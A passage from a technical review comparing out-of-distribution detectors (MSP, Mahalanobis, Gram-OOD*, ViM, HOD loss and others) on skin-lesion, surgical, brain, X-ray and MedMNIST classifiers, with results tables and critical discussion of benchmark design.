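| Colorectal tissue | 98.6 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Everyday photographs | 90.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
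| Healthy skin, clinical | 81.5 | 31.4 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Healthy skin, dermoscopic | 77.2 | 54.3 | 18.6 | 23.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| Lesion behind a box | 72.1 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Lesion behind a box, 70% set | 63.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MSP, the probability of the top diagnosis, did worst on the images that look least like lesions. Its AUROC on colorectal tissue was only 36.7%, so this network was usually more confident about an image of bowel tissue than about a real skin lesion. With the other three networks, the AUROC on the same images was between 57.4% and 75.7%. The four networks were almost equally accurate in diagnosis but behaved differently on unfamiliar images. On all four, MSP accepted a larger share of the everyday photographs than of the dermoscopic crops of healthy skin.

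Part of the reason could be that the networks were trained on everyday photographs before lesions, so everyday photographs still produce strong features. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require comparing a network that started from ImageNet weights with one trained on lesions from scratch. Huang and colleagues do not report which weights the four networks started from.

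The "unbiased" Mahalanobis detector has the opposite problem. It accepted 8% of everyday photographs, 31% of clinical pictures of healthy skin and 54% of dermoscopic crops of healthy skin. On the other three networks, it accepted between 63% and 68% of the dermoscopic crops. This is probably because the crops have the same magnification and lighting as the training images, almost all of which show some healthy skin around the lesion. A crop differs only in lacking the lesion, which may barely change its distance from the average lesion image.

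Gram-OOD*'s improvement over this detector was also largest on healthy skin. On everyday photographs, Gram-OOD* did better than the "unbiased" Mahalanobis detector with two of the networks and worse with the other two.

The two Mahalanobis columns show how much a detector can gain from seeing OOD images in advance. The method measures a distance at each layer and needs OOD examples to learn how to weight each layer. The tuned version, which later papers also use for comparison, learned these weights from OOD data, while the version that Pacheco and colleagues call unbiased presumably used no images from the test set. On dermoscopic healthy skin, tuning removed about two thirds of the errors. A clinic can't tune a detector on images it doesn't expect, so the unbiased column is more realistic.

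### Later results with the same sets

Huang and colleagues fit a separate detector to each of the network's early layers, use a Gram matrix near the end, and then pick the layer that rejects the most images from the OOD set being tested. Because they choose the layer separately for each set, the method requires knowing the type of OOD image in advance, although it looks like the most reliable method in the table. With DenseNet-121, it used layer 25 for everyday photographs, layer 3 for dermoscopic healthy skin and layer 74 for clinical healthy skin. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs OOD data and suggest reusing their published layers when there is none, but that would still require guessing the type of image.

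For dermoscopic healthy skin, the best layer was the first, second or third on all four networks. These early layers may respond to the skin's unusual uniformity, but they could also respond to traces of the cropping. Enlarging a small crop to the size of a normal image blurs it, and a detector that relies on the blur would not recognise healthy skin in a sharp picture. Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

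The results on the two sets with black boxes are also odd. According to both later papers, the box in the second set covers about 70% or more of the lesion. If part of the lesion remains visible, these images should be harder to reject, but every detector in Huang and colleagues' comparison had a higher AUROC on this set than on the first, with all four networks. Its boxes may be larger than the description suggests. The size of the black area probably matters more than how much of the lesion it hides, and results on these two sets are weak evidence about performance on natural images.

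HideCam, from *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images*, makes OOD images for training. It finds the part of a training image that most influenced the diagnosis and covers it with healthy skin from the same image. The network then learns features that place these altered images away from real lesions and place lesions with the same diagnosis close together. To score a new image, the detector finds the nearest training images and checks whether the new image would also be among their nearest neighbours.

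HideCam works very well on dermoscopic images of healthy skin, where its error rate is 4.4%, compared with 23.9% for Gram-OOD*. But the training images it makes are dermoscopic pictures with the lesion hidden under healthy skin, so they are almost the same as the images in this test set. On clinical photographs of healthy skin and on everyday photographs, HideCam beat Gram-OOD* by less than 3 percentage points. When the researchers left out the altered images, the average error rate over the six test sets rose from 5.2% to 30.9%. As with outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, training on examples of what to reject seems to help most with images that resemble those examples.

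With ISIC 2018 as the training data, the same method had an average error rate of 0.2%. ISIC 2018 has fewer sources than ISIC 2019, and a more uniform training set makes other images easier to detect. The healthy-skin crops come from ISIC 2019, so some of them probably also come from a hospital absent from the 2018 training data, and the detector could reject them because they were taken with a different camera.

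A more recent study supports the main findings of 2020, that low confidence is a poor guide to unrelated images and that the choice of network matters a great deal. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ISIC lesions. MSP accepted 59% of the natural images from iSUN with the smaller network and 65% with the larger one. On one set of chest X-rays, the rates were 79% and 99%. FeatureNorm, a detector based on the strength of the features, had an AUROC of 90% on those X-rays with the smaller network and 23% with the larger one.

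The study's proposed detector darkens the parts of the image that support the predicted diagnosis and measures how much the features change. The features of a lesion image should change a lot, because the network relied on the lesion. Those of an unrelated image should change less, because it usually has no single region that matters so much. With the two networks, the detector accepted 17% and 32% of the natural images, and no more than 3% of the chest X-rays in the set just mentioned. The researchers did not test it on healthy skin or on an unfamiliar diagnosis, which the 2020 results suggest would be harder.

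### Diagnoses missing from training

An image of an unfamiliar skin disease is closer to the training data than any of the six sets. HideCam tested this case by training on seven of the eight ISIC 2019 diagnoses and using the eighth as OOD, leaving out each diagnosis in turn. The AUROC was between 62% and 74%. At the usual threshold, the detector accepted 88% of melanomas when melanoma was left out, and 93% of common moles when they were left out. The same method accepted about 5% of the images in the six sets.

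These error rates may be close to the lowest possible for this task. Dermatologists find some melanomas hard to tell from moles, and a network not trained to separate the two may produce similar features for both, as in the earlier experiment with cats and dogs.

The ISIC 2019 challenge tested the same ability by including an outlier class. *Anomaly detection for skin lesion images using replicator neural networks* (2021) concludes from the results that no participant reached satisfactory specificity for this class and that some ignored the problem. (Specificity is the share of images from the other classes that a system correctly keeps out of this one.) Judging by the participants' reports, all those who did try appear to have relied on the softmax output of their classifiers.

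Using features instead of the softmax output would not have solved the problem that MSP has on the six sets. Pacheco and colleagues also tried their detectors on the unknown class, and the AUROC was between 52% and 56% for the Mahalanobis detector and about 70% for Gram-OOD*, depending on the network. The Mahalanobis detector was barely better than guessing. Gram-OOD* was clearly better, but a clinic using it would still have many missed outliers or many false alarms.

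In *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Combalia, Hueto and colleagues (2020) run a classifier repeatedly with random variation and measure how uncertain its predictions are. They report that this detects both difficult and OOD images in the ISIC 2018 and 2019 data. However, the two kinds of image need different responses. For a difficult melanoma, one of the available labels is correct, and the classifier's best guess may be useful to a doctor. For a disease the classifier wasn't trained on, every available label is wrong.

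Detectors can also reject rare diseases that the classifier was trained on. Mohseni and colleagues found that detectors are biased towards the diseases with the most training images, which in ISIC data are common moles. A detector might therefore reject a dermatofibroma, which has few training examples, more readily than a mole, although both are ID. An overall AUROC doesn't show this bias because moles make up most of the ID test images.

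### Rare conditions in ordinary photographs

The largest experiment on unfamiliar diseases is in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, by a team at Google. It used ordinary photographs instead of dermoscopic images. Medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii took up to six pictures of each of 14,427 cases with consumer cameras, and dermatologists supplied the diagnoses.

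The team treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as in-distribution and the other 199, some with only one case, as outliers. Because the classifier trained on some of the outliers, the team split them by condition: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. No condition appeared in more than one group, so a detector could not succeed in the test by remembering particular rare diseases.

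The simplest way to use the training outliers is a single extra class for all of them, which the paper calls a reject bucket. The team argued that one class can hardly hold 68 very different conditions, and gave each condition its own class. The network then has 94 outputs. Their hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss adds two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

The fine term is the usual training loss for the 94 classes. The coarse term adds up the probabilities of the 26 ID conditions and, separately, those of the 68 outlier conditions, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct group's total. Suppose a training case has a rare condition, and the network gives a probability of 0.2 to that condition, 0.5 to the other outlier conditions combined and 0.3 to the ID conditions. The fine term is 1.61, because the network gave the exact condition a low probability.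 The coarse term is only 0.36, because it gave the outlier conditions a total of 0.7.

At test time, the OOD score is the total probability of the 68 outlier classes, 0.7 in this example. An unfamiliar condition can get a high score by matching several of these classes a little, even if it doesn't match any one of them well.

The team compared the methods on a large ResNet that Google had first trained on JFT, a collection of natural images much larger than ImageNet.

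| Method | Uses outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on ID conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | no | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| MSP | no | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | yes | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | yes | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Separate outlier classes, λ = 0 | yes | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| HOD loss, λ = 0.1 | yes | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |

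Most of the improvement in AUROC over the reject bucket comes from separating the outlier classes. The coarse term lowers FPR95 by 7 points but adds only about 1 percentage point of AUROC, no more than the variation between repeated runs. The weight λ has to be small. At λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 71.3% and the accuracy on ID conditions to 50.5%, probably because training then favored separating common from rare conditions over diagnosis.

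The training outliers also had to be varied. With 17 outlier conditions, the AUROC was 73.1%, only slightly better than MSP without any training outliers. It rose to 77.4% with 34 conditions and was still rising at 68. The team also compared starting weights. With the HOD loss, ImageNet weights gave 77.0%, and JFT weights, which were trained on more everyday photographs, gave 79.4%. Training the ImageNet weights further on about 271,000 unlabelled skin photographs gave a similar gain with one method (78.8%) but very little with another (77.2%).

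The best result came from combining five networks with two different kinds of initial training. This combination had an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 61.4%. If FPR95 is defined as it is in this report, a system set to accept nearly all the common conditions also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones, even with hundreds of rare cases to learn from.

The Mahalanobis detector came last here, although it did far better than MSP on the six sets above. The team attributes this to the method having to estimate about 260,000 covariance values from 512 features, with too few cases of some conditions to do so. The type of OOD image probably matters too. A rare rash differs from common ones in small details, which may lie in directions where the features of familiar rashes already vary widely.

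The team also assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis, whether or not the condition was familiar, and 0.5 to a refusal to diagnose a familiar condition. The total penalty was lowest when the system caught 92% of the outliers. Outliers made up 44% of the test cases but only about 22% of the whole collection. If they are rarer in practice, unnecessary refusals would account for more of the penalty, and the best threshold would probably be more lenient.

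### Are unrelated images the easier task?

The Google team says that rejecting non-dermatology images and poor-quality pictures is comparatively easy, and criticises earlier studies for concentrating on it. Google's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2022) explains that differences between two skin conditions are subtler than differences between two datasets. Neither text tests the claim with unrelated images.

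HideCam reports an AUROC of 97% on everyday photographs but at most 74% on a diagnosis missing from the training data, using the same kind of network and the same scoring method. Gram-OOD* also reports worse results on the unknown class of ISIC 2019 (an AUROC of about 70%) than on everyday photographs (an error rate of 12%), though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

MSP is an exception. Its AUROC on everyday photographs was between 47% and 62% with the four lesion classifiers, lower than the 72% it reached on unfamiliar conditions in the Google experiment. The two experiments used different networks and training images, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests that the claim holds only for detectors that use the features. A product that relies on the top probability could fail on an everyday photograph as easily as on an unfamiliar skin condition.

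### Skin tone

Few of these experiments report results by skin tone. The Google team had Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from 1 (palest) to 6 (darkest), for 1,543 of its 2,129 test cases. The team compared its best system with a simpler one of five networks with ImageNet weights and a reject bucket.

| Skin type | ID cases | Outlier cases | AUROC, simpler system | AUROC, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
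| 1 and 2 | 209 | 127 | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 364 | 249 | 78.2% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 333 | 215 | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 28 | 18 | 77.3% | 94.3% |

The table shows no sign that detection is worse on darker skin, but it includes only 46 cases with skin types 5 and 6. By a standard approximation, the 77.3% for this group has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a serious disadvantage could easily have gone unnoticed. The team warns against firm conclusions. The group's 17-point improvement is large but may partly be due to chance.

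These figures compare common and rare conditions within the same skin type, so they don't show whether a single threshold for everyone would reject more ID cases from people with dark skin. A detector could have the same AUROC in every group and still reject more of these cases if dark skin lowers the scores of ID and OOD images alike. Since types 5 and 6 made up only 3% of the cases with a known skin type, a feature-based detector might well give their images lower scores.

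*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) also compares detection across skin tones, because most collections of skin images contain few examples of dark skin. Its detector slightly alters each image, then searches the features for groups of unusually strong responses. The studies that reused the healthy-skin sets of Pacheco and colleagues do not report results by skin tone, although photographs of healthy dark skin would be an especially useful test.

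### Ink and colour charts

Lesion images often contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, such as pen marks or a printed colour chart. The lesion still has a correct diagnosis, so this is a covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts such images as OOD, because the artefacts can make the classifier less accurate and are not recorded in the image's metadata.

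The researchers tested whether a detector finds ink and colour charts more easily when they look like the lesion. They sorted ISIC images by hand and trained networks on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or charts to separate benign from malignant lesions. They then tested detectors on 2,358 images with ink and 8,964 with colour charts, grouped by the colour of the ink or chart. They ran 40 detection methods on several networks and repeated the training with 25 random seeds.

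Most of the 40 methods did significantly worse when an object's colour differed from the lesion's, although one might expect an object that resembles the lesion to be harder to notice. For example, the average lesion in the data is reddish brown, and the Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. The name of the effect refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit.

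Images with red ink might differ from images with black ink in other ways, for instance because hospitals use different pens. To rule out such differences as the explanation, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts, turning red, orange and yellow ones black and giving green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion. They left the rest of each image unchanged. They conclude that bias in the dataset does not account for the effect.

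Feature-based detectors lost more than those based on the classifier's output, although they did better on most of the sets discussed above. Anthony and colleagues found that changing an object's colour moves the features mostly in directions in which the training features vary widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. Black ink may therefore change the features considerably but add little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues also found that removing these directions from the features reduced the effect for several detectors.

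The analogy with human attention is looser than the name suggests, because this explanation depends only on the variance of the features. The explanation is also consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet features improved when it weighted all directions more equally.

The effect applies to small objects. Anthony and colleagues left out charts that covered 10% or more of the image because detectors found them easily whatever their colour. This matches the 2020 results, in which nearly every feature-based detector rejected the black boxes. Anthony and colleagues also cite work showing that the best layer for detecting one kind of object with a Mahalanobis detector can be the worst for another. This fits the earlier results, where the layers that Huang and colleagues selected differed from one set to the next.

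## Experiments across other medical images

Researchers who have tested detectors on medical images mostly found that the ones that do well on everyday photographs don't also do well there, although they disagree about which detectors to use instead. Most published comparisons use everyday photographs, so someone who needs a detector for an X-ray or surgery classifier will probably start from rankings that may not apply.

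### Unrelated images, bad images and unseen diseases

In an early test in 2020, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers on four kinds of medical image: frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and stained slides of lymph nodes. They tested the frontal X-ray classifier on unrelated images, including natural images, symbols, random noise and X-rays of other bones, and on badly prepared images, including side views and X-rays of children. For unseen diseases, they trained the classifier on 10 of the 14 findings in its dataset and tested it on the other four: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs.

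The researchers used a few of the OOD sets to configure each detector and tested it on the rest, because a developer can collect some odd images in advance but can't foresee them all. With the X-ray and retina classifiers, many detectors could detect unrelated and badly prepared images. On images of unseen diseases, no detector did significantly better than chance across all repeated runs with either X-ray classifier. For tissue slides, the researchers had no set of unseen conditions to test.

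A plain binary classifier, trained on examples to separate ID from OOD images by their features, had the best average accuracy, and a Mahalanobis detector also did well. Cao and colleagues report that their ranking was almost the opposite of one from a 2018 study of natural images, although they used the same code for the methods that both studies tested. But the binary classifier had a large advantage because, for unrelated images, it learned from three different OOD sets. Cao and colleagues suspect that this variety explains its success. Gutbrod and colleagues criticise Cao and colleagues' study for using only basic detectors and, in most settings, a single OOD set.

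### Twenty-four detectors on three medical classifiers

OpenMIBOOD is a much larger test, with 24 detectors and 14 datasets. All the detectors work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Gutbrod and colleagues built three classifiers by taking networks pretrained on everyday photographs or videos and retraining all their layers on medical images.

| Benchmark | Classifier's task | First training | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
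|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | dividing cells, lookalikes or other tissue | ImageNet-1K | other cancers, some from dogs | cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR | six surgical instruments, or none | ImageNet-1K | other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney operations | bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 | healthy brain or Alzheimer's disease | Kinetics-400 videos | strokes, tumours, CT scans | heart and abdomen scans |

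Detectors that use only features did best on all three benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 66% on tissue, 71% on surgery and 92% on brain scans. Detectors that use only the class outputs averaged 56%, 49% and 52%, the last two close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the brain benchmark, three of these detectors, including MSP, had identical AUROCs on each set. With only two classes, all three rank the scans by the gap between the two logits, so their scores differ but their rankings are the same.

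### When confidence is higher on unfamiliar images

The surgical benchmark has the most surprising results. On the two far-OOD sets, MSP had an average AUROC of 32.5% and ViM had 55.3%, although ViM reached 81.1% on the near-OOD sets. The table gives AUROC in percent for each set. MDSEns is a Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from all layers of the network.

| OOD set | MSP | Energy | ODIN | ViM | MDSEns |
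|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder operations, other instruments | 61.7 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 96.7 |
| Bowel operations | 54.2 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
| Kidney operations on pigs | 34.6 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 91.7 | 99.9 |
| Bowel polyps | 28.5 | 27.4 | 83.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Eye surgery | 36.6 | 41.3 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 97.0 |

An AUROC of 28.5% means that the classifier is more confident about a random polyp image than about a random ordinary gallbladder frame roughly 72% of the time. If a hospital sent the images with the lowest confidence scores to a doctor for review, the doctor would see mostly ordinary frames, while most of the polyp images would pass. Raising the threshold would not help much, because to catch 95% of the polyp images, MSP would have to reject 403 of the 427 ordinary test frames.

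Reversing the rule, so that the detector rejects images classified with high confidence, would raise the result on the polyps from 28.5% to 71.5%. But it would lower the result on the gallbladder operations with other instruments from 61.7% to 38.3%. To choose the better rule, the hospital would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

Gutbrod and colleagues traced the problem on the pig operations to one label, "grasper". The classifier's average confidence in this label was 79% on in-distribution frames and 94% on frames from the pig operations, which show robotic instruments absent from training. In a map of the features, these frames clustered near the grasper class. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use the label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. Some robotic instruments do grasp tissue, so a few of these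 labels may be defensible, but that would not justify higher confidence than on real examples from the training domain.

ViM did well on these frames, with an AUROC of 91.7%, even though they lie near the grasper class, probably because its residual covers directions that the logits don't capture. On the polyps, ViM did no better than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors only on validation images from the near-OOD sets, which may have worsened some detectors' results on the polyp and eye-surgery images.

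The choice of ID test frames may also have lowered the scores. All 427 come from a single operation that the classifier had not trained on. The benchmark's smoky test frames come from five operations, including the four that supplied the training frames. On frames with a medium amount of smoke, MSP and the nearest-neighbour detector both had an AUROC of 24%, which means that they usually scored smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones.

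Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the poor results on smoke to its often drifting away from the instrument, where the image has little effect on the classifier's output. That would explain an AUROC of about 50%, but not 24%. The reversal more likely occurs because the smoky frames show patients and lighting that also appeared in the training data. If the single ID operation was unusual, that would lower the AUROC on every OOD set in this benchmark, but it would not explain the large differences between detectors, which all used the same ID frames.

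Reversed confidence also occurred outside surgery. The brain classifier learned from T1-weighted MRI scans. On T2-weighted scans, which show the same tissues with different brightness, MSP had an AUROC of 19% and ViM had 100%. High confidence on distant images is a risk but does not always occur, since MSP reached 81% on the tissue benchmark's far-OOD sets.

### Is "no instrument" a wrong answer for a polyp?

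The surgical classifier has a class for frames without an instrument. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp images show an instrument, so "no instrument" is the correct label for the other 990. Gutbrod and colleagues report that the classifier gave this label higher scores on the polyp images than on ID frames. An AUROC below 50% could just mean that an instrument's absence is easier to see in a polyp image than in an average gallbladder frame. About 46% of the ID test frames also belong to this class, so the comparison is partly between two groups of images with the same correct label.

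Almost the entire polyp set is contamination under the strict definition in *In or Out?*. Under OpenOOD's label rule, the images count as covariate shift because they have a trained label but an unfamiliar appearance. Gutbrod and colleagues instead class the set as far-OOD because it comes from an entirely different medical field.

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a shift matters only if it affects something relevant to the task. If a classifier's task is to name the foreground object, a known object on a new background is not OOD. For a surgical classifier, the instrument is the object and the bowel is background, so the polyp images would be acceptable. But they also list body area as one of seven factors that matter in medical imaging, because a medical classifier should serve one fixed area. On that basis, a picture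 of the bowel is OOD for a gallbladder classifier whether or not it contains an instrument.

Accepting these 990 images is not an error if the hospital uses the detector to catch wrong labels, but it is a serious one if the detector is meant to notice that someone has connected the wrong camera or is using the software for the wrong procedure. The second purpose seems more relevant for images this far from the intended use, since the next frame may well contain an unfamiliar tool. Still, the polyp result is weak evidence that the classifier is confidently wrong.

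The pig operations provide better evidence for that. The eye operations use entirely different instruments, but surgical videos usually include moments with no instrument in view, so part of that set may have the same problem as the polyps.

### What the best detector responds to

MDSEns had the highest average AUROC on the near-OOD sets, 96%, compared with 81% for ViM in second place. Gutbrod and colleagues marked this result as potentially misleading. Like the tuned Mahalanobis detector for skin lesions, MDSEns learns its layer weights from validation images that include OOD examples. These examples came from the same near-OOD collections as the test images, so MDSEns had been tuned on other frames from the same kinds of operation. The other detectors also used these validation images, but mostly to choose a few settings.

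The tuning can't fully explain the results, because MDSEns also scored between 97% and 100% on the far-OOD sets, which weren't used to choose the weights. MDSEns seems to have learned to rely on something most of the sets share.

Results on the tissue benchmark suggest that MDSEns succeeds mostly by detecting covariate shift, such as a change of scanner or staining method. The benchmark's near-OOD images come from seven groups of slides, all with cancer types that differ from the training data. In five groups, the scanner or staining method also differs, and MDSEns had an AUROC of about 99% or higher. The other two groups come from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training data, and on these its AUROC fell to 71.5% and 73.8%. This fits its use of early layers, which register colours and edges.

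A detector of this kind could be useful in a hospital, mainly for flagging images from unfamiliar equipment. MDSEns had an AUROC of 99% on slides of the same cancer from other scanners. If a hospital bought one of those scanners, the detector would flag nearly every slide, including those the classifier labels correctly. It would be much less reliable at detecting an unfamiliar cancer on slides from the hospital's existing scanner.

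### Rankings on medical images and on ImageNet

Gutbrod and colleagues compared their results with the same 24 detectors' results on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent. The medical column is the average over the near-OOD sets of the three benchmarks. The ImageNet columns show the near-OOD average and the result on textures. SCALE is a variant of ASH that enlarges activations without removing any.

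| Detector | Medical, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.1 | 54.5 | 93.3 |
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Residual | 79.8 | 48.4 | 87.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 78.6 | 55.4 | 89.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6 | 71.1 | 97.1 |
| SCALE | 59.7 | 81.4 | 97.6 |
| ReAct | 58.7 | 77.4 | 92.8 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 79.6 | 97.9 |
| MSP | 53.2 | 76.0 | 82.4 |
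| Energy | 48.8 | 76.4 | 88.5 |
| DICE | 44.5 | 75.2 | 92.3 |

The five best detectors on medical images rank between 19th and 24th on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. SCALE and ASH, the two best on the near-OOD sets, rank 10th and 12th on medical images. Someone who chose a detector by its ImageNet near-OOD rank would have picked one only slightly better than chance on the medical sets.

The texture column is a somewhat better guide to the medical results, but a good result on textures doesn't guarantee a good result on medical images, even among classifiers of the same general type. ViM is first on textures and second on medical images, while ASH and SCALE nearly match ViM on textures but fail on the medical sets.

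Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why features work better on medical images. Medical images vary less than everyday photographs (the standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 for the tissue and surgery images and 0.23 for ImageNet), and medical classifiers have few classes. Both could make the training features more compact, so that an unfamiliar image stands out more clearly. Gutbrod and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

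Differences between the test sets may also explain this. ImageNet's near-OOD sets are photographs of new objects, with no deliberate change of appearance, while most of the medical near-OOD sets come from another scanner, hospital or type of operation. The medical sets may have more in common with ImageNet's far-OOD sets, where feature-based detectors also tend to do better. In the two groups of tissue slides without an obvious covariate shift, ViM's AUROC was 62% and 51%, and MSP's was 60% and 54%. The advantage of feature-based detection disappears there, even though these are still medical images and the classifier still has only three classes.

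The small number of classes could also matter because a three-class network has only three logits, so a detector that uses only the class outputs receives much less of the information in the network's features. But in Huang and Li's experiments with photographs, MSP did much better with 50 classes than with 1,000, so having few classes cannot be enough to make it fail.

All 24 detectors work with ordinary classifiers, and none uses a vision-language model, so this benchmark has no counterpart to the CLIP results on textures. A medical version of the CLIP tests would depend on how well the model matches a phrase such as "a surgical grasper" to a frame from an operation.

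### Chest X-rays, where the Mahalanobis detector does poorly

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also compared the same methods on photographs and medical images, but reached a different conclusion about which to prefer. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector was the best single-network method, with an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 96.4% for ODIN and 93.9% for MSP.

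They then trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. One had to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and its OOD images showed fractures. The other had to distinguish lung opacity (a cloudy area) from fluid around the lungs, and its OOD images showed fractures or pneumonia.

| Detector | Photographs | Heart or collapsed lung | Opacity or fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
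| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |

The Mahalanobis detector went from the best of the three to the worst on the first X-ray task and was barely better than guessing on the second. Berger and colleagues first suspected that the layer they used, with about 400,000 values per image, was too large for the method, but shrinking it made the AUROC slightly worse. When they plotted the features, the two trained diseases were not clearly separated and the fractures overlapped with both, so measuring distance to the centre of each disease could do little to distinguish them.

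In the X-ray experiments, ODIN's improvement over MSP came entirely from altering the image before scoring it. ODIN changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The method relies on this raising confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. The alteration also pushed every confidence score on the first task very high, which made it hard to set a usable threshold. Rescaling the logits spread the scores out again without changing the AUROC.

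These results conflict with OpenMIBOOD, where the last-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged 79% on near-OOD images and ODIN only 54%. The type of shift may explain the difference for the Mahalanobis detector. All of Berger and colleagues' X-rays come from one collection and differ mainly in the disease, as in the two groups of tissue slides where every feature-based detector struggled. This explanation doesn't fit ODIN, which reached only 60% and 53% on those slides.

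ODIN's success with X-rays also contrasts with the results of Cao and colleagues, who tested it among other methods and found that none reliably recognised unseen lung diseases. Their classifier had learned ten findings instead of two, and the held-out diseases were different. Until someone repeats the test with the same diseases and settings, ODIN's high scores on X-rays are weak evidence for using it elsewhere.

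### Results on MedMNIST

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) used MedMNIST, a family of small medical image sets in a standard format. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify organs in horizontal slices of abdominal CT scans. Their near-OOD sets were vertical CT slices and chest X-rays, and their far-OOD sets were tissue slides, dermoscopic images, retinal photographs and blood cells.

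MSP had an AUROC of 85.5% over all these images, and the Mahalanobis detector had 64.7%, which is the opposite of what OpenMIBOOD's results would suggest. ViM was the best of the ten existing methods, at 88.1%, and the results of both studies support choosing it. ReAct and ASH also did well here, at about 87%, although they did poorly in OpenMIBOOD.

These averages pool all the OOD images. About 42% of the images come from one set of chest X-rays and fewer than 4% are dermoscopic, so a detector could fail on every skin lesion without much effect on its average. The images are also only 28 pixels wide, too small to show much of the fine texture of a full-size image.

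Lotfi and colleagues also report that MSP would have to reject 100% of the ID images to catch 95% of the OOD images, with a confidence interval from 44% to 100%. That interval seems strangely wide for a test with more than 17,000 ID images. A likely cause is that the computer rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for roughly 5% of the OOD images. No threshold can separate those images from ID images with the same score, so catching any of them means rejecting every image. An AUROC of 85.5% does not reveal this problem.

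Their own detector is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the training features to a standard bell curve. Because of this reversibility, the detector can calculate how probable new features are under the training data. It uses features from all five stages of the ResNet and reached 93.8% overall, with perfect scores on the far-OOD sets.

Its average on the near-OOD sets was 90.2%. It scored about 98% and 99% on the two sets of chest X-rays, so its average on the vertical CT slices must have been around 82%. These slices show abdominal organs from a different angle, and many of them would count as covariate shift under the label rule.

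*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, instead of a classifier. The method adds noise to a test image in five small steps and records what the network would remove at each step and how this changes between steps. It then compares these records with those for in-distribution images.

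Experiments on other medical images directly tested what a model gains from training on everyday photographs. With blood-cell images as ID data and unfamiliar blood-cell classes as OOD data, a model trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 59.7%, compared with 88.6% for a model trained on blood cells and 89.6% for one trained on tissue slides. On a pneumonia test, the ImageNet model scored 45.6% and the tissue-slide model 86.8%. Training on a mixture of medical image types gave worse results than training on tissue slides alone, so the amount and consistency of the training images also seem to matter.

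The ImageNet model had no further training on medical images, unlike the classifiers in OpenMIBOOD. Its poor result therefore suggests that a detector needs some medical training, though it doesn't show that starting a medical classifier from ImageNet weights is a mistake.

Abdi and colleagues also tested GLOW, an older flow model that estimates the probability of the pixels themselves. Its average AUROC was 56% on the near-OOD sets and 35% on the far-OOD sets. With COVID-19 chest X-rays as ID data, its AUROC was 9% on images from other medical datasets, which means GLOW usually rated them as more normal than the X-rays. So softmax confidence is not the only score that can be reversed on distant images. Lotfi and colleagues avoided pixels for this reason and applied their flow to features instead. It did much better, although the two experiments used different ID data.

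### Detecting wrong answers instead of unfamiliar images

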